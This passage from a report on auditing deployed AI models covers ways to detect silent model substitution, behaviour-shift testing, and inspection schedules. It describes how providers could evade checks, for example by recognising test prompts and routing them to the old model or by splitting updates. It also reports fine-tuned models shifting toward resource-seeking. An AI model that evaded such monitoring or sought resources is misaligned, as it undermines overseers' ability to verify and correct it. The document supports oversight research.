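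Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, return these probabilities. The newer method by Lalanne and his co-authors needs only text. It looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break this near-tie, so that only one of the words still appears.

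An unchanged model can also give the same word several times by luck. With two equally likely words, three answers all match 25% of the time, so a test with one prompt and three answers would raise too many false alarms. If the verifier uses five independent prompts, the chance that all five get matching answers is only 0.1%. With five prompts and three answers each, Chauvin and colleagues could tell altered models from unaltered ones about as well as with probabilities, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year.

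In a 23-day trial, eight of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One change matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one. The trial suggests about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier figure, but it was short and covered different endpoints.

A provider might also replace the model for only some requests, to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test adjusts for that shift and then counts the answers that still look odd. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the test can't be used on most leading commercial models.

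| Method | What the verifier needs | Charges | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities from the provider | $0.14 a year, hourly | Ranks an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time |
| Finely balanced prompts | Text only | $2.20 a year, hourly | The same measure, 90% |
| *API-TAIL* | Text and a copy of the advertised model | Under $0.16 per 200 requests, plus computing | At most 6.9% false alarms at 26 honest endpoints |

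In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave *API-TAIL* at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that replaced 10% of answers. In one exception, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never detected it at that rate, even with 400 requests. When another provider served the same old version, the test caught it 69% of the time with 200 requests. An average miss probability would hide this difference.

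Providers can also obstruct or evade such tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from some models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks of those models impossible there. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep sending them to the old model. None of these methods works on models that a company uses only internally, so the verifier needs access inside the company to check them.

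### Finding out whether a change matters

An alert from these methods could mean a new model, a weaker safeguard or just different hardware. The cheapest next step is to send the same set of requests to the old and new versions and compare the responses. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing a request to answering it. If the type changes for 12 out of 1,000 requests, inspectors can start with those 12. The count misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is dangerous, so inspectors also have to score the content of the answers.

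*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares model versions one prompt at a time, using the betting method described earlier. The auditor bets that the versions behave differently and can set a tolerance, which slightly reduces the payout on every bet so that small differences don't add up and trigger an alarm.

Changes in rare behaviour take many more tests to detect. Kaplan considers a study in which a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the usual formula, a verifier would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, with a 5% false-alarm probability. Because rewording a question doesn't produce independent answers, Kaplan treats six wordings of one question as a single unit. Kaplan also compares a model with itself to see how large a difference arises by chance.

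His experiments show how a change in settings can invalidate a clean result. He fine-tuned two small models, one of which reasons before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, that model behaved no differently after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. But when its reasoning was switched off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so inspectors should test both settings and treat a switch between them as a change to the system.

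The harm was also concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, such as seeking resources, so an overall score would have missed it. Both models were small and Kaplan altered them on purpose, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

### Using cheap alerts to call inspectors

Chauvin and his co-authors suggest using their probability checks to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. But if inspectors visited after every alert, the verifier would again be inspecting every update, at a cost of 18.8 units a year. The verifier therefore needs another test between the alert and the visit.

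Suppose a monitor notices all six updates in the earlier example, at negligible cost. After each one, the verifier runs an automatic behaviour test that costs 0.1 units, flags 90% of updates that introduce a violation and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Inspectors visit only after a flag, and also make one routine visit a year. With six equal updates, the yearly cost is:

- 0.6 units for the automatic tests
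- 2.2 units for about 0.74 triggered visits
- 3 units for the routine visit
- 3.8 units for violations that the automatic test or the triggered visit missed

The total is 9.6 units, compared with 12.7 for the best calendar. This is almost as cheap as inspecting only the major updates in the other example, even though nobody here knows in advance which updates are risky. The saving depends on the automatic test and the inspectors missing different violations. Without the routine visit, a missed violation could last for years, because every later test would compare the system with a version that already had the fault.

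The alarm limit can be much lower for calling in inspectors than for stopping an operator. In the licensing example, a visit was worth its cost once the belief passed 4.9%. Under Shiryaev's rule, a single week with six failures raised the belief to 28%, which was high enough to send inspectors but far too low to support a claim that the safeguard had failed.

Economic theory supports this combination. Barilla finds that as the fixed cost of an update approaches zero, the best plan is to wait or to keep confirming the current belief with tiny amounts of information, until rare news suddenly changes that belief. An automatic monitor works in much the same way, and it has the same benefit as whistleblowers' reports in the model by Che and colleagues.

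### When operators decide what counts as a change

Abraham and Bucknall point out that many rules require a new check after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either term. The operator then usually decides whether a change qualifies, as with the Illinois law. Even an honest operator may call a risky update minor, because Kaplan's examples show that an update can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch.

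An operator that wants to avoid an inspection has a further reason to call an update minor. If it does this for one of each year's two major updates, inspectors come once a year, and the expected yearly cost rises from 8.8 units to 12.5, about the same as for a calendar schedule. If it does this for both, inspectors never come, and a violation costs 100 units a year until somebody finds it by other means.

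An operator can also split a large change into small ones. If a rule requires a check when more than 2% of outcomes change, twelve monthly updates that each change 1% would never trigger one, though together they could change up to 12%. The verifier can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one it inspected instead of the previous one.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the operator's judgement: a change in capability, a measured shift in behaviour, and a change to a system component. Outsiders could check for the first two by testing the model, if the company lets them. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage such tests, so Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for testing in the public interest. To detect changes to components such as filters and permissions,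 the verifier would need a log that the operator can't edit.

The customer can also decide when to accept a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses building on other companies' models run automatic tests before adopting an update, and block any update that fails. A regulator could require the same of developers, so that faults the tests detect never reach users. This works only if the old version stays available during the tests, which isn't guaranteed when a provider replaces its models silently.

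Where the verifier still has to rely on the operator's labels, it can inspect a random sample of the updates labeled minor. In the earlier deterrence example, a 25% chance of inspection was enough to make an operator comply. With four minor updates a year, this adds an average of one visit a year and would raise the cost of the schedule from 8.8 units to at most 11.8. That is still cheaper than the calendar schedule, but only if the operator faces a penalty for false labels and the verifier learns about every update, including any the operator doesn't report.
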